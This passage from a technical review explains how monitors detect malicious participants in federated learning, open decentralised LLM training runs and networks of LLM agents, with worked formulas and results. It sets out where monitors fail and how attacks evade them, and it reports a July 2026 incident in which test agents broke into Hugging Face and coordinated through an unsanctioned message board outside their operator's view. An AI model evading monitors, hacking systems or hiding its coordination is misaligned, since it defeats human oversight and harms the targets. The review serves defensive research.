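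CustodianFL's proofs hide the thresholds from the nodes, whereas Lesaignoux and colleagues make theirs public. Hiding a threshold makes it harder for attackers to learn, but it also prevents nodes from judging whether it is reasonable. Unless the coordinator commits to a threshold before it sees the scores, it could also choose one that excludes a particular node, and the proof would still be valid.

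### Whether the rule itself is any good

A valid proof shows that the coordinator applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule is a good one. In the one-parameter example, cosine similarity is the same for all five updates, so the rule of Lesaignoux and colleagues would admit them all and restore their original lengths. The coordinator could then prove that 2.04, the distorted average, was the correct result of applying the rule.

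The rule can also exclude an honest node. Suppose four hospitals each send (1, 0) and a fifth, whose patients have a rare disease, sends (0.6, 0.8). The reference is (4.6, 0.8). The first four updates each have a similarity of 0.99 to the reference, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.903, the value used in the overhead tests, the coordinator must exclude the fifth hospital, and the proof will confirm that it applied the rule correctly.

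The main experiment tested the rule on 30 nodes learning to read handwritten characters, under six kinds of attack, with 10 to 40 per cent of the nodes malicious. The rule classified every node correctly under five of the attacks. Under the sixth, its accuracy was about 91 per cent when 10 per cent of the nodes were malicious and about 81 per cent when 40 per cent were. Flagging no nodes would have been 90 and 60 per cent accurate, so the rule was barely more accurate than that when 10 per cent were malicious.

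Lesaignoux and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each method lost compared with training without an attack, averaged over three datasets:

| Method | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FLAegis, an earlier method of theirs that is impractical to prove | 1.8 |
| The provable rule | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.8 |
| Krum, given the true number of malicious nodes | 4.1 |
| SafeFL | 21.9 |

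SafeFL classified nearly all nodes correctly in Dou and colleagues' own experiments, so its result here is a reason to be cautious about tests that researchers run on their own methods. The provable rule did about as well as the median, which excludes no nodes. Its advantage is that it needs no sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove. The 0.9-point gap between FLAegis and the provable rule gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by choosing a provable rule.

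### A public record instead of a proof

Keeping a record that others can check afterwards is a cheaper way to hold a coordinator to its rules. Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, put such a record on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries no single party can change. Their system is meant for open training. The coordinator still combines the updates on its own computer, and a program on the blockchain records the steps and handles the money:

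1. The coordinator publishes the starting model and the rules, and pays rewards into a pool.
2. A node reserves a place in the round by paying a deposit. After training, it uploads its update to outside storage and records the update's fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. The coordinator scores and combines the updates. It records the new model's fingerprint, the updates it included and their scores.
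4. The program refunds deposits and credits rewards. A node forfeits its deposit if it publishes nothing or if its update is missing or malformed.

An auditor can later download the updates, repeat the calculation and compare the resulting model's fingerprint with the recorded one. Balla and Lalis describe this audit as weaker than a cryptographic proof of correct aggregation. The coordinator can still cheat, but cheating would leave evidence. The audit also requires access to each included update, which secure aggregation prevents.

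The program checks that the rewards were calculated correctly from the scores, but not that the scores were right. A node with score s receives a share of the pool equal to s^γ divided by the sum of s^γ over all the included updates, where the operator sets γ between 1 and 2. For two nodes with scores of 1 and 3 and a pool of 100, the rewards are 25 and 75 when γ is 1, and 10 and 90 when γ is 2. An auditor can check whether the nodes deserved their scores only if the coordinator publishes its test data or commits to its scoring procedure in advance.

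In a test with 200 nodes and 12 rounds, the record required 5,026 blockchain transactions. Reserving places and publishing fingerprints accounted for 87 per cent of the computing charge, which Ethereum-type blockchains measure in units called gas. This comes to about 300,000 gas per node per round, and its price depends on the network. The models and updates filled 145 megabytes of outside storage, while their fingerprints took up less than 0.2 megabytes. The shared model was exactly as accurate as one trained without the record. Balla and Lalis ran everything on a local test blockchain, so the results don't include the delays of a public network.

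### Checking the model that the coordinator sends out

A malicious coordinator may also want the nodes' data. It can send an altered model that causes a node's update to reveal far more about its training examples than usual, and some of these attacks are designed to work even under secure aggregation. Checking the coordinator's calculation afterwards doesn't help, because by then the node has already sent its update.

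AuditFL and VeilFL both record a public fingerprint of each round's model, so a node can check that it received the official version and not one made specially for it. This check would not reveal an altered model that the coordinator sent to everyone.

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) proposes that nodes inspect the model before they train it. Changes to the model's structure are the easiest to stop, because standard software gives an error or ignores the extra parts when a model doesn't match the expected design. For changes to the parameters, the paper proposes a detector that looks for statistical irregularities. A node that finds any can skip the round, which protects its data and saves computation.

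Wang and Li dispute earlier claims that some of these attacks are undetectable. They argue that an attack can't be both highly effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions, where nodes take several training steps per round and use modern model designs. They suggest that such systems may not strictly need a detector. They base their argument on a review of known attacks, so they can't rule out better ones. They also found that an existing check missed some altered models with conspicuously abnormal parameters, which is a reason for nodes to use more than one check.

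## Monitors at work in open training runs

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which nodes were malicious because they had set them up. The operators of an open training run don't know this, since anyone can register a node, and the network pays in cryptocurrency for useful updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a monitor that has scored the nodes in two such runs. Both runs took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network made up of separate markets called subnets, and trained large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, from early 2026, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than those behind the leading models.

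Open runs divide the coordinator's job between a validator and the nodes. The validator runs the monitor, publishes the scores and chooses which updates to use. Each node then downloads the chosen updates and combines them on its own hardware, so all the nodes should end up with the same new model.

### Copying and duplicate registration

Every node needs the chosen updates, so they are public. To collect payment without doing the work, a node can therefore present another node's update as its own, or one operator can register several nodes that all send the same update. A quality test alone can't detect this, since a copy of a good update is as good as the original.

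Honest operators lose money when another operator's nodes send copies. Suppose ten equally good nodes share 100 coins per round, so each earns 10. If one operator registers ten more nodes that send copies, each of the 20 nodes earns 5, and that operator collects 55 coins for the work of one node. Copying also harms the model. If a round combines 15 updates and six of them are identical, the model learns from only ten different updates, and one of those has 40 per cent of the weight.

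Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, describe a third way to collect unearned payment, which is to resubmit the same valuable update in later rounds. Their proposed design, which nobody has yet built, would pay only for the part of an update that moves the model in a new direction. An operator who split one update among 100 identities would then earn no more than with one.

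### How Gauntlet scores a node

To test an update fully, the validator has to run the model on text, which takes too much computation to do for every node in every round. Gauntlet therefore runs quick checks on many nodes and a full test on a few that it picks at random.

A node fails the cheap checks if its update is missing, has the wrong format or arrives outside a short time window at the end of the round. It also fails if its copy of the model has drifted too far from the validator's copy. To measure this, each node sends two numbers from every table of parameters in its model, and the validator computes

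sync score = (1 / αN) · Σᵢ |wᵢ(validator) − wᵢ(node)|

where N is the number of parameters it compares and α is the step size. The nodes keep only the signs of the combined update, so each round moves a parameter up or down by α. The score is therefore a rough count of how many rounds the node has fallen behind. If α is 0.001 and the parameters differ by 0.004 on average, the score is 4. The limit is 3, so the node fails.

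Each failure multiplies one part of the node's score, μ, by 0.75. After five failures, μ falls to 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent, of its starting value if nothing else changes it. For example, a μ of 0.6 would drop to 0.14. The validator doesn't ban the node, so an operator who repairs a bad internet connection can recover the score. The checks that take little compute always cover the nodes whose updates currently count, so the validator can quickly replace any that fail.

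The full test is a loss test, like some of those that other monitors use. The validator measures how wrong the model's predictions are before and after it applies the node's update:

loss score = L(w) − L(w − βΔ)

Here L is the loss on a random sample of the training text and w is the current model. The update Δ has the opposite sign from the updates in earlier formulas, so the validator subtracts it. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the node scores 0.004, and if it rises to 3.010, the node scores −0.010. The factor β is smaller than the step that the nodes use in training because a single update is noisier than an average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps made the ranking of nodes inconsistent.

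This test suits open runs better than it would suit a group of hospitals. FLTrust's coordinator has to collect clean examples that resemble data it can't see, whereas Gauntlet's validator already has the public training text. The nodes also draw on the same pool of text, so an honest node has little reason to send an unusual update, unlike the hospital with the rare disease. That would change if operators brought their own data.

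To find nodes that copy, the validator assigns each node some text of its own to train on in every round. It then computes the loss score twice, once on the assigned text and once on random text. Let s be +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less. The validator updates μ by

new μ = γ · (old μ) + (1 − γ) · s

With γ = 0.9, a μ of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success and falls to 0.35 after a failure. A node that trains on its assigned text should succeed more often than not. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, its μ will average 0.6. A copier submits another node's update, which has no special connection with the copier's own assigned text, so it succeeds about half the time and its μ stays near zero.

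A single comparison is therefore very weak evidence, and even ten are not many. If a monitor required at least eight successes out of ten, a copier would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, while an honest node with an 80 per cent success rate would have a 32 per cent chance of being flagged. Gauntlet avoids such a hard cut-off by changing μ gradually.

### From ranking to payment

Loss scores fluctuate from round to round, even when a node's behaviour doesn't change. Comparisons within a round are more stable, and Lidin and colleagues observed that nodes which processed more text ranked higher. The validator therefore treats each full test as a match between the nodes it has picked. It feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that works even when each player competes only occasionally. A node's final score is its OpenSkill rating multiplied by μ.

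The validator turns the scores into payments by subtracting the lowest score from every score, squaring the results and paying the nodes in proportion. Three nodes with scores of 1, 3 and 5 therefore receive nothing, 20 per cent and 80 per cent. AuditFL also squares the scores and pays in proportion when γ is 2, but without the subtraction.

Lidin and colleagues squared each node's margin over the lowest score so that operators would run one strong node instead of many weak ones. Suppose an operator's ten graphics cards (GPUs) could earn one node a margin of 10, or ten nodes a margin of 1 each, and the squares of all other nodes' margins add up to 100. The single node would get 100/200, or half of the money, and the ten nodes would together get 10/110, or 9 per cent. Squaring discourages operators from dividing real work, but it makes undetected copying more profitable. Ten identical nodes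 with margins of 10 each would get 1,000/1,100, or 91 per cent. The payment formula therefore depends on the comparison of assigned and random text to keep copies from scoring well.

The scores also determine which updates enter the model. In the first run, the top 15 nodes each had a weight of one fifteenth, and the rest had a weight of zero.

### The two runs

The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Lidin and colleagues believe it was the first in which anyone could help train a language model from scratch without approval. The second run produced the model Covenant-72B in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as the largest of its kind.

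| | 1.2-billion-parameter run | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 100 to 200 billion (estimate) | About 1.1 trillion |
| Updates combined per round | 15 | At most 20, on average 16.9 |
| Nodes in the full test per round | 5 | A subset, size not given |
| Malicious nodes identified | Not reported | Not reported |

The smaller model did about as well as one that the researchers trained centrally, scoring 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 per cent on three standard tests, compared with 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9 for the central model. The comparison is loose because the central model was trained on 120 billion tokens and nobody knows exactly how many the nodes processed. The smaller model improved faster than the central one in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments led some operators to do extra work.

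Covenant-72B required much more of its nodes, each of which needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and trained for 20 minutes per round. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta. It scored 80.6 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter, that the model's standard design may seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026" and that the way it was trained is more remarkable.

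In the second run, an average of 24.4 nodes sent updates each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. Each round had only 20 places, so an average of at least 4.4 nodes would have missed out even if every update had been good, and the difference of 7.5 is therefore not the number of bad nodes. The validator probably also rejected updates when there was room for them, because an average of 3.1 places stayed empty. The paper mentions failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons for rejection but gives no count for each, so the number of bad nodes is unknown.

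At least 70 different registrations contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the number of participants, because a registration can change owners. But one participant can also hold several registrations, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants.

### What Gauntlet can miss

In their first paper, Lidin and colleagues admit two gaps in Gauntlet. It may fail to detect a malicious node at all, and a malicious node may send one harmful update before its score falls. The second gap arises because the validator fully tests only a few nodes in each round. If 25 nodes take part and the validator tests five at random, a given node has a 20 per cent chance of being tested in each round. It has a 33 per cent chance of going untested for five rounds, during which its earlier rating may keep it among the top 15.

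Both runs therefore limit what any single update can do. In the first, the nodes scale all updates to the same length before combining them. If one of 15 updates were 100 times as long as the others, it would account for 88 per cent of the total length without scaling and 6.7 per cent with it. The second run scales updates relative to their median length, much as FLAME does. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of bad nodes in the first run, but give no figures. Scaling doesn't close the first gap, because an update of ordinary length can still plant a backdoor that a loss test misses.

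Neither paper reports a false positive rate, a false negative rate or a known attack. The first paper comes closest to testing the monitor, with a simulation of three nodes. One node trained on the usual amount of text, one trained on twice as much, and one had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings soon separated them. The simulation is useful evidence about how the monitor rates productive and faulty nodes, but it included no malicious ones.

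The quality of the finished models doesn't show how well Gauntlet detects attackers. The models may have turned out well because Gauntlet excluded attackers, because scaling limited the harm, or because nobody tried to sabotage the runs. The organisers could learn more by registering their own nodes in a trial run, having some copy other nodes' updates or send harmful ones, and counting how many of these nodes the monitor caught. Two earlier decentralised runs, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), avoided part of the problem because, according to the Covenant-72B paper, they accepted only approved nodes.

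### Verifying the work

A validator can also check whether a node did the computation it claims to have done. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run that used this approach for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing answers and learning from their scores. Untrusted nodes generated the answers and sent a compact record of their computations with each batch. The validator used a method called TOPLOC to check each record against the answers.

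Checking the answers took as little as a hundredth of the time it took to generate them, because a model has to produce text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. The validator can save more time by checking only a random sample of batches. Nodes receive a reward for valid batches and a penalty for invalid ones, and since they don't know which batches the validator will pick, they have a reason to do all of them properly.

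Verification checks whether a node did the prescribed computation, while Gauntlet scores how much the node's contribution improves the model. A node may run the right program on false data and produce correct but harmful results, so INTELLECT-2 also checks the data. A node that departs from the prescribed procedure may also do better than one that follows it. Lidin and colleagues wanted operators to try better settings and use more text, which a strict check of the computation would penalise. A validator that recomputed every node's work in Covenant-72B would also need about as much hardware as all the nodes together.

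*EigenAI* (2026) applies a strict form of recomputation to finished models, which only answer users' requests. If somebody disputes an answer, a committee repeats the computation on trusted hardware, and each member votes on whether the result matches the original byte for byte. At least two thirds must agree. This comparison is fair only if honest machines always produce identical output from the same input. Ordinary GPUs don't guarantee that, so EigenAI makes its computations deterministic.

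### Forfeited deposits

In EigenAI, an operator whose answer doesn't match loses money it deposited in advance. The deposit is usually called a stake, and its forfeiture is called slashing. Gauntlet reduces a bad node's future income, which matters little to an operator who plans to leave. A deposit gives every operator something to lose from the start. It also makes false identities expensive, since 100 nodes with a deposit of $200 each would tie up $20,000.

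The deposit needed to deter cheating depends on how often the validator checks. Suppose a node gains $10 each time it cheats unnoticed, the validator checks 5 per cent of tasks, and a check always reveals cheating. On average, the node gains 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 per attempt and loses 5 per cent of its deposit, so cheating stops paying once the deposit exceeds $190. If the validator checks only 1 per cent of tasks, the deposit has to exceed $990.

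Large forfeits are dangerous for honest operators because checks can be wrong. If one check in 200 wrongly fails an honest node, and the validator checks 5 per cent of tasks, the node has a 22 per cent chance of losing its deposit over 1,000 tasks. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) found in simulations that forfeiting the whole deposit left every type of calculating cheater with a loss of 84 to 87 per cent, but every false alarm also wiped out an honest operator's deposit. Systems in use therefore take only part of the deposit.

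A partial forfeit weakens deterrence. In the example with 5 per cent of tasks checked, if an operator forfeits only a tenth of the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $1,900 to be a deterrent. The same paper proposes a mechanism that uses an operator's record, in part to set the size of the forfeit. In simulations, getting the same protection from more frequent checks alone took up to 2.5 times as many checks, and under some conditions no rate of checking was high enough.

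Deposits can also create a conflict of interest. EigenAI divides forfeited deposits between the challenger and the committee members who checked the answer, so those members profit if they find against the operator. Routine checks don't have this problem because they can't lead to a forfeit. They are meant to make operators expect inspection at any time.

### Who controls the validator

On Bittensor, several validators can score the same nodes, and Yuma consensus combines their scores to set payments. Validators must also put up a stake and face penalties for dishonest or faulty work. In the first Gauntlet run, however, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of the top 15 nodes and told newcomers where to find the current model. Nodes could ignore the list, but their models would diverge from the validator's and their scores would fall. Lidin and colleagues chose this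 arrangement because it was simple, and say that later versions could share these powers.

Having several validators doesn't help much if one is far richer than the rest. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes FLock, a system in which nodes and validators both pay deposits, and a node's final score is the average of the validators' scores, weighted by stake. Suppose one validator has a stake of 60 and gives a node 0.2, while two others have stakes of 20 each and give it 0.9. The final score is 0.48. FLock pays validators more the closer their scores are to the final score. The first validator is 0.28 away and the other two are 0.42 away, so the two that agree with each other count as less accurate.

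Control of the whole network came into dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralization theatre". Both men helped write the first Gauntlet paper. Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades. He also accused Steeves of suspending emissions, the newly issued coins that fund payments, to Covenant's subnets, and of pressuring the company by selling tokens.

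Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's three subnets because they weren't running, and that this had changed emissions as anyone's trade would. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

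Even on Steeves's account, a large investor can reduce the money available to a subnet's nodes by selling the subnet's tokens, however accurately the monitor scores the nodes. If Dare is right about upgrades, one person could also change the rules validators work under. To limit that power, Onobhayedo and Oamen propose a compulsory delay between announcing a rule and applying it. They would also tie each round to the rules in force at the time, so nobody could change that round's rules afterwards. A delay gives operators time to object or leave, but it doesn't stop a determined majority from adopting a bad rule.

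After the dispute, Steeves introduced a scheme called Conviction, under which a subnet owner shows commitment by locking up tokens for a fixed period. *From crisis to conviction*, in the community newsletter TAO Times, records an objection that disgruntled node operators might use the scheme to remove an owner. That would give operators leverage over whoever maintains the monitor that scores them. Changing the people in charge can also change the monitor. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reports that Steeves rebuilt Covenant's former subnet with a new mechanism within four days of the company's departure.

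### Newer runs

Other decentralised runs followed in 2026. In June a project called Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of GPUs of different kinds, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece. At a Bittensor conference in late September, the team behind the Chutes subnet announced a training run for a model of the same size on consumer GPUs. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release, gives the run's cost as $6,500 but has no information about malicious nodes.

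The rebuilt subnet, Teutonic, compares whole models instead of scoring single updates. Node operators take the current best model, train it further and submit the result as a challenger. The challenger replaces the current model only if it predicts text better by a statistically reliable margin. The first competition ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and produced a model with 10 billion parameters. The model's page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I* on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists 2,163 contests, of which challengers won 203, or about 9 per cent.

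This removes much of the need to identify malicious nodes, since a challenger that makes the model worse should lose whatever its operator intended. An idle node that resubmits the current model should also lose. However, the contest still tests loss, so a model that predicts ordinary text better could win even if it contains a backdoor. Some of the last winners were also probably not real improvements, since the page lists the 191st winner as the best model even though 12 later ones won their contests.

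## Detecting malicious agents in networks of language models

Trained language models can also work together in a network whose nodes are called agents. An agent is a language model with a role, a memory and tools such as web search or email. In each round, every agent reads messages from some of the others, writes a response and passes it on. After several rounds, the operator takes a final answer, for example by majority vote.

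A monitor for a network of language models reads text and tool use instead of numerical updates. An attacker may want the agents to give a wrong answer, disclose private data or misuse a tool, and may start by corrupting only a few of them. The harm then spreads through messages, because an honest agent may repeat a false claim it has just read. The number of agents the monitor should flag can therefore grow from round to round. In federated learning, by contrast, an honest node keeps training honestly whatever the other nodes send.

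Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this spread in *G-Safeguard*. In one test, agents running DeepSeek-V3 answered common-sense questions in a star network, where one central agent connects all the others. The share of agents that gave wrong or harmful responses rose from 25 per cent at the start to 74 per cent after three rounds. This share includes honest mistakes. On school maths problems, discussion lowered it in several networks despite the attackers.

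### From messages to a score

G-Safeguard, the monitor that Wang and colleagues propose, runs after every round:

1. It draws the network as a graph, with a point for each agent and a link from each sender to each recipient.
2. An embedding model turns the text into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Each agent gets a vector for what it has written so far, and each link gets one for the messages it has carried.
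3. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector with information from the agents that send it messages and from the links between them.
4. A detector turns the updated vector into a raw score z and then into a probability that the agent is malicious, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 2 gives 88 per cent, and −2 gives 12 per cent.
5. The monitor removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so the others stop receiving its messages.

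In a simplified example of the third step, each agent has one number, and a higher number means more suspicious text. Suppose A (0.9) writes to B (0.1), and B writes to C (0.2). If each agent's new number is the average of its own and its sender's, B rises to 0.5 and C falls to 0.15. After a second pass, B is at 0.7 and C at 0.33, so A's text has affected the score of an agent two links away. This helps the monitor find agents that A has misled, but B now looks suspicious even if it ignored A. The real network learns from examples how much weight to give the neighbours.

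Those examples were conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. Wang and colleagues could label the attackers because they had assigned them. They tested the monitor on five language models, five sets of tasks and four network shapes (chain, tree, star and random). On common-sense questions, it lowered the share of bad responses after three rounds by about 21 percentage points on average, and from 74 to 29 per cent in the star network of DeepSeek agents. A monitor trained on networks of eight agents also worked on larger ones, lowering the share from 51 to 12 per cent with 65 agents and from 23 to 2 per cent with 80.

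When the attack aimed at tool misuse and the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of bad responses was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. In the star network, it was 25 per cent with the monitor and 17 per cent without. The detector may have learned patterns typical of GPT-4o-mini and cut off the wrong agents. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that G-Safeguard can't prevent the initial damage, since it flags an agent only after reading what the agent has sent.

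### Learning without labelled attacks

Labelled examples exist only for attacks that somebody has already thought of. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) proposes XG-Guard, which instead learns from conversations that contain no attacks. It averages the agents' vectors to find the theme of a conversation and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. Like most monitors that compare updates with one another, it needs an honest majority.

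XG-Guard computes one score, S, from each agent's whole response and another, T, from its individual tokens, since the harmful part of a response may be only a few words long. It puts both on the same scale and combines them:

total = S + cov(S, T) · T

The covariance, cov(S, T), is positive if the two scores tend to rise together across the agents and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. With S = 1.5, T = 2 and a covariance of 0.8, the total is 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1. If the covariance is negative, the formula still adds the whole-response score unchanged but reverses the sign of the token score's contribution.

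The token scores also show which words raised an agent's total. In the published examples, the highlighted text included phrases an agent used to press others to accept a claim or to ask for personal details. An operator can check the highlighted words before acting on a flag. However, XG-Guard sometimes highlights punctuation marks, because the embedding model mixes the meaning of nearby words into them.

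Pan and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows the range over the four network shapes and includes BlindGuard, an earlier monitor that also needs no labelled attacks:

| Task and target of the attack | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
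| Common-sense questions, instructions | 75–84% | 87–91% | 98–100% |
| Exam questions, instructions | 81–84% | 92–95% | 98–100% |
| School maths, instructions | 56–74% | 97–99% | 98–99% |
| Tool use, tools | 80–94% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Open questions, memory | 76–87% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Common-sense questions, memory | 71–78% | 91–96% | 95–96% |

XG-Guard comes close to G-Safeguard on most tasks without needing labels. The paper's claim that it exceeds 90 per cent in every setting is slightly overstated, since two of the 24 results are 87.1 and 89.8. Its performance depends heavily on how it combines the scores S and T. When the researchers simply averaged them, the AUC for tool misuse in a tree network fell from 99.6 to 48.3 per cent.

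They also tried three general methods for finding unusual points in graphs, which often did little better than guessing. One, DOMINANT, had an AUC of only 27 to 33 per cent on common-sense questions with false memories. With DOMINANT silencing the wrong agents, 41 per cent of responses in the chain network were bad, compared with 21 per cent without any monitor.

The AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks the agents, so the operator must still decide how many to flag. In these tests XG-Guard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores, which is the right number for the usual test network of eight agents and three attacks. In a conversation without an attack, the same rule would cut off three honest agents. MultiKrum's fixed f has the same drawback.

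### Checking a message before delivery

Cutting off an agent comes too late if it has already emailed private data to a stranger. It also costs the network that agent's work, and in a star, silencing the central agent ends nearly all communication. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, therefore check each message before it reaches its recipient. Their monitor, from June 2026, works as follows:

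1. It adds the message to the recipient's vector in a simulated copy of the network.
2. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the other agents. Each of its two layers stands for one round of communication.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the predicted state of each agent and of the whole network. It has seen only attack-free conversations, so, as with FedNIA's autoencoder, a large error suggests something unfamiliar.
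4. If any error is above its threshold, the monitor intervenes. It blocks a harmful message from outside. If somebody has altered a message between two honest agents, it discards the message and asks the sender to write it again.

SAIGuard sets its threshold with Iglewicz and Hoaglin's median-based score, using a cut-off of 3 instead of 3.5. It computes the median and the median absolute deviation from attack-free conversations, so an attacker can't raise the threshold during operation, whereas malicious nodes can raise FedNIA's.

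Shi and colleagues compared the monitors on networks of eight agents with three attacks. The table gives the attack success rate by the target of the attack, averaged over the four network shapes, and the accuracy on the agents' actual tasks:

| Monitor | Instructions | Tools | Memory | Messages in transit | Average | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 63.8% |
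| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 89.8% |

About four fifths of SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard comes from the attacks on memory. The size of the lead is uncertain because XG-Guard did better in Pan and colleagues' own test, which used the same source of tasks. It kept the rate between 2 and 6 per cent there, compared with 39 per cent in the test against SAIGuard. The rate without a monitor was also lower in Pan and colleagues' test, at 18 to 27 per cent, so the two tests were not equally hard.

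Task accuracy also favours SAIGuard for repairing agents, which has little to do with detecting them. When SAIGuard finds that an attacker has changed an agent's instructions, it replaces them with harmless ones so the agent can go back to work. On exam questions and maths problems, the researchers count the network as correct if at least half of its agents are. In a network of eight, four must be right, even if a monitor has cut off three and only five remain. Repairing agents is a real advantage, but G-Safeguard or XG-Guard might gain from it too.

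On the open questions, 98.4 per cent of the messages that SAIGuard flagged were harmful, and it missed 1 per cent of the harmful ones. Its precision would be lower where attacks are rarer. Removing the simulation of how messages spread lowered the F1 score only from 98.7 to 96.0 per cent. SAIGuard checks only text, so it could miss harmful content in an image.

### A language model as the monitor

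*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to monitor the other agents and explain its findings in words, whereas the monitors above reduce each conversation to vectors and scores. Before the network starts work, SentinelAgent maps which agents and tools can reach one another and drafts lists of normal and dangerous paths through the map. Security experts then correct the lists. While the agents work, it checks their permissions against fixed rules and uses specialised language models to look for signs of manipulation in messages and tool calls. It also compares the sequence of steps with the dangerous paths, so it can detect a harmful chain in which each step looks harmless on its own. If a path looks dangerous but a second, stricter check of its steps finds nothing wrong, a person decides.

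He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on two systems. One was an email assistant with three agents. One attack on it aimed to send false information in the user's name, and another aimed to obtain details from the user's calendar. Both attacks took the same route through the agents as legitimate replies, so SentinelAgent had to check the content as well as the path. It detected both, as well as an attempt to steal data through Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. These case studies show that SentinelAgent can catch and explain particular attacks, but they can't show how often it misses an attack or wrongly flags an honest agent.

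In their paper, He and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent, but they acknowledge that its language model can make things up and that hostile text can influence it. That influence is hard to avoid because the monitor has to read what the attacker wrote. Suppose the agents act on 10 per cent of harmful messages and the monitor misses 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, 1 per cent of the harmful messages do harm. If the monitor and the agents run the same model and the same messages mislead both, the monitor catches none of the messages the agents act on, and 10 per cent do harm.

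A misled SentinelAgent could also do damage, because it sees the whole network and can rewrite messages. G-Safeguard and XG-Guard are less vulnerable because they only compute scores and can't follow instructions in the text, though an attacker's wording can still shift those scores. Fixed permission rules are safer still. If software outside the language model lets an email agent write only to people in the user's address book, no message can create an exception.

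### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used it. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

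Better detection alone might not have prevented this. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using a message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. The incident also shows a weakness of graph-based monitors, which draw their links from the channels the operator knows about. These agents ran in separate, isolated environments, so a graph of the intended system would have had no links between them.

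The incident does not show how well G-Safeguard or any other monitor described here would have performed. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. By its own assessment, the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The outside inquiry can't settle how OpenAI handled the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the June alert and the week it took to identify the agents after the break-in ended.

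## How often monitors err, and whom they wrongly exclude

One way to measure how often a monitor flags honest nodes is to run it when no node is malicious, so that every flag is a false positive. Dou and colleagues did this in 2025 with SafeFL and seven other detectors. In the main version of the test, 100 nodes trained on CIFAR-10 images for 1,500 rounds. About half of each node's images came from one class and the rest from the other nine, so the data were non-IID, though every node had images from every class.

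### False alarms when nobody attacks

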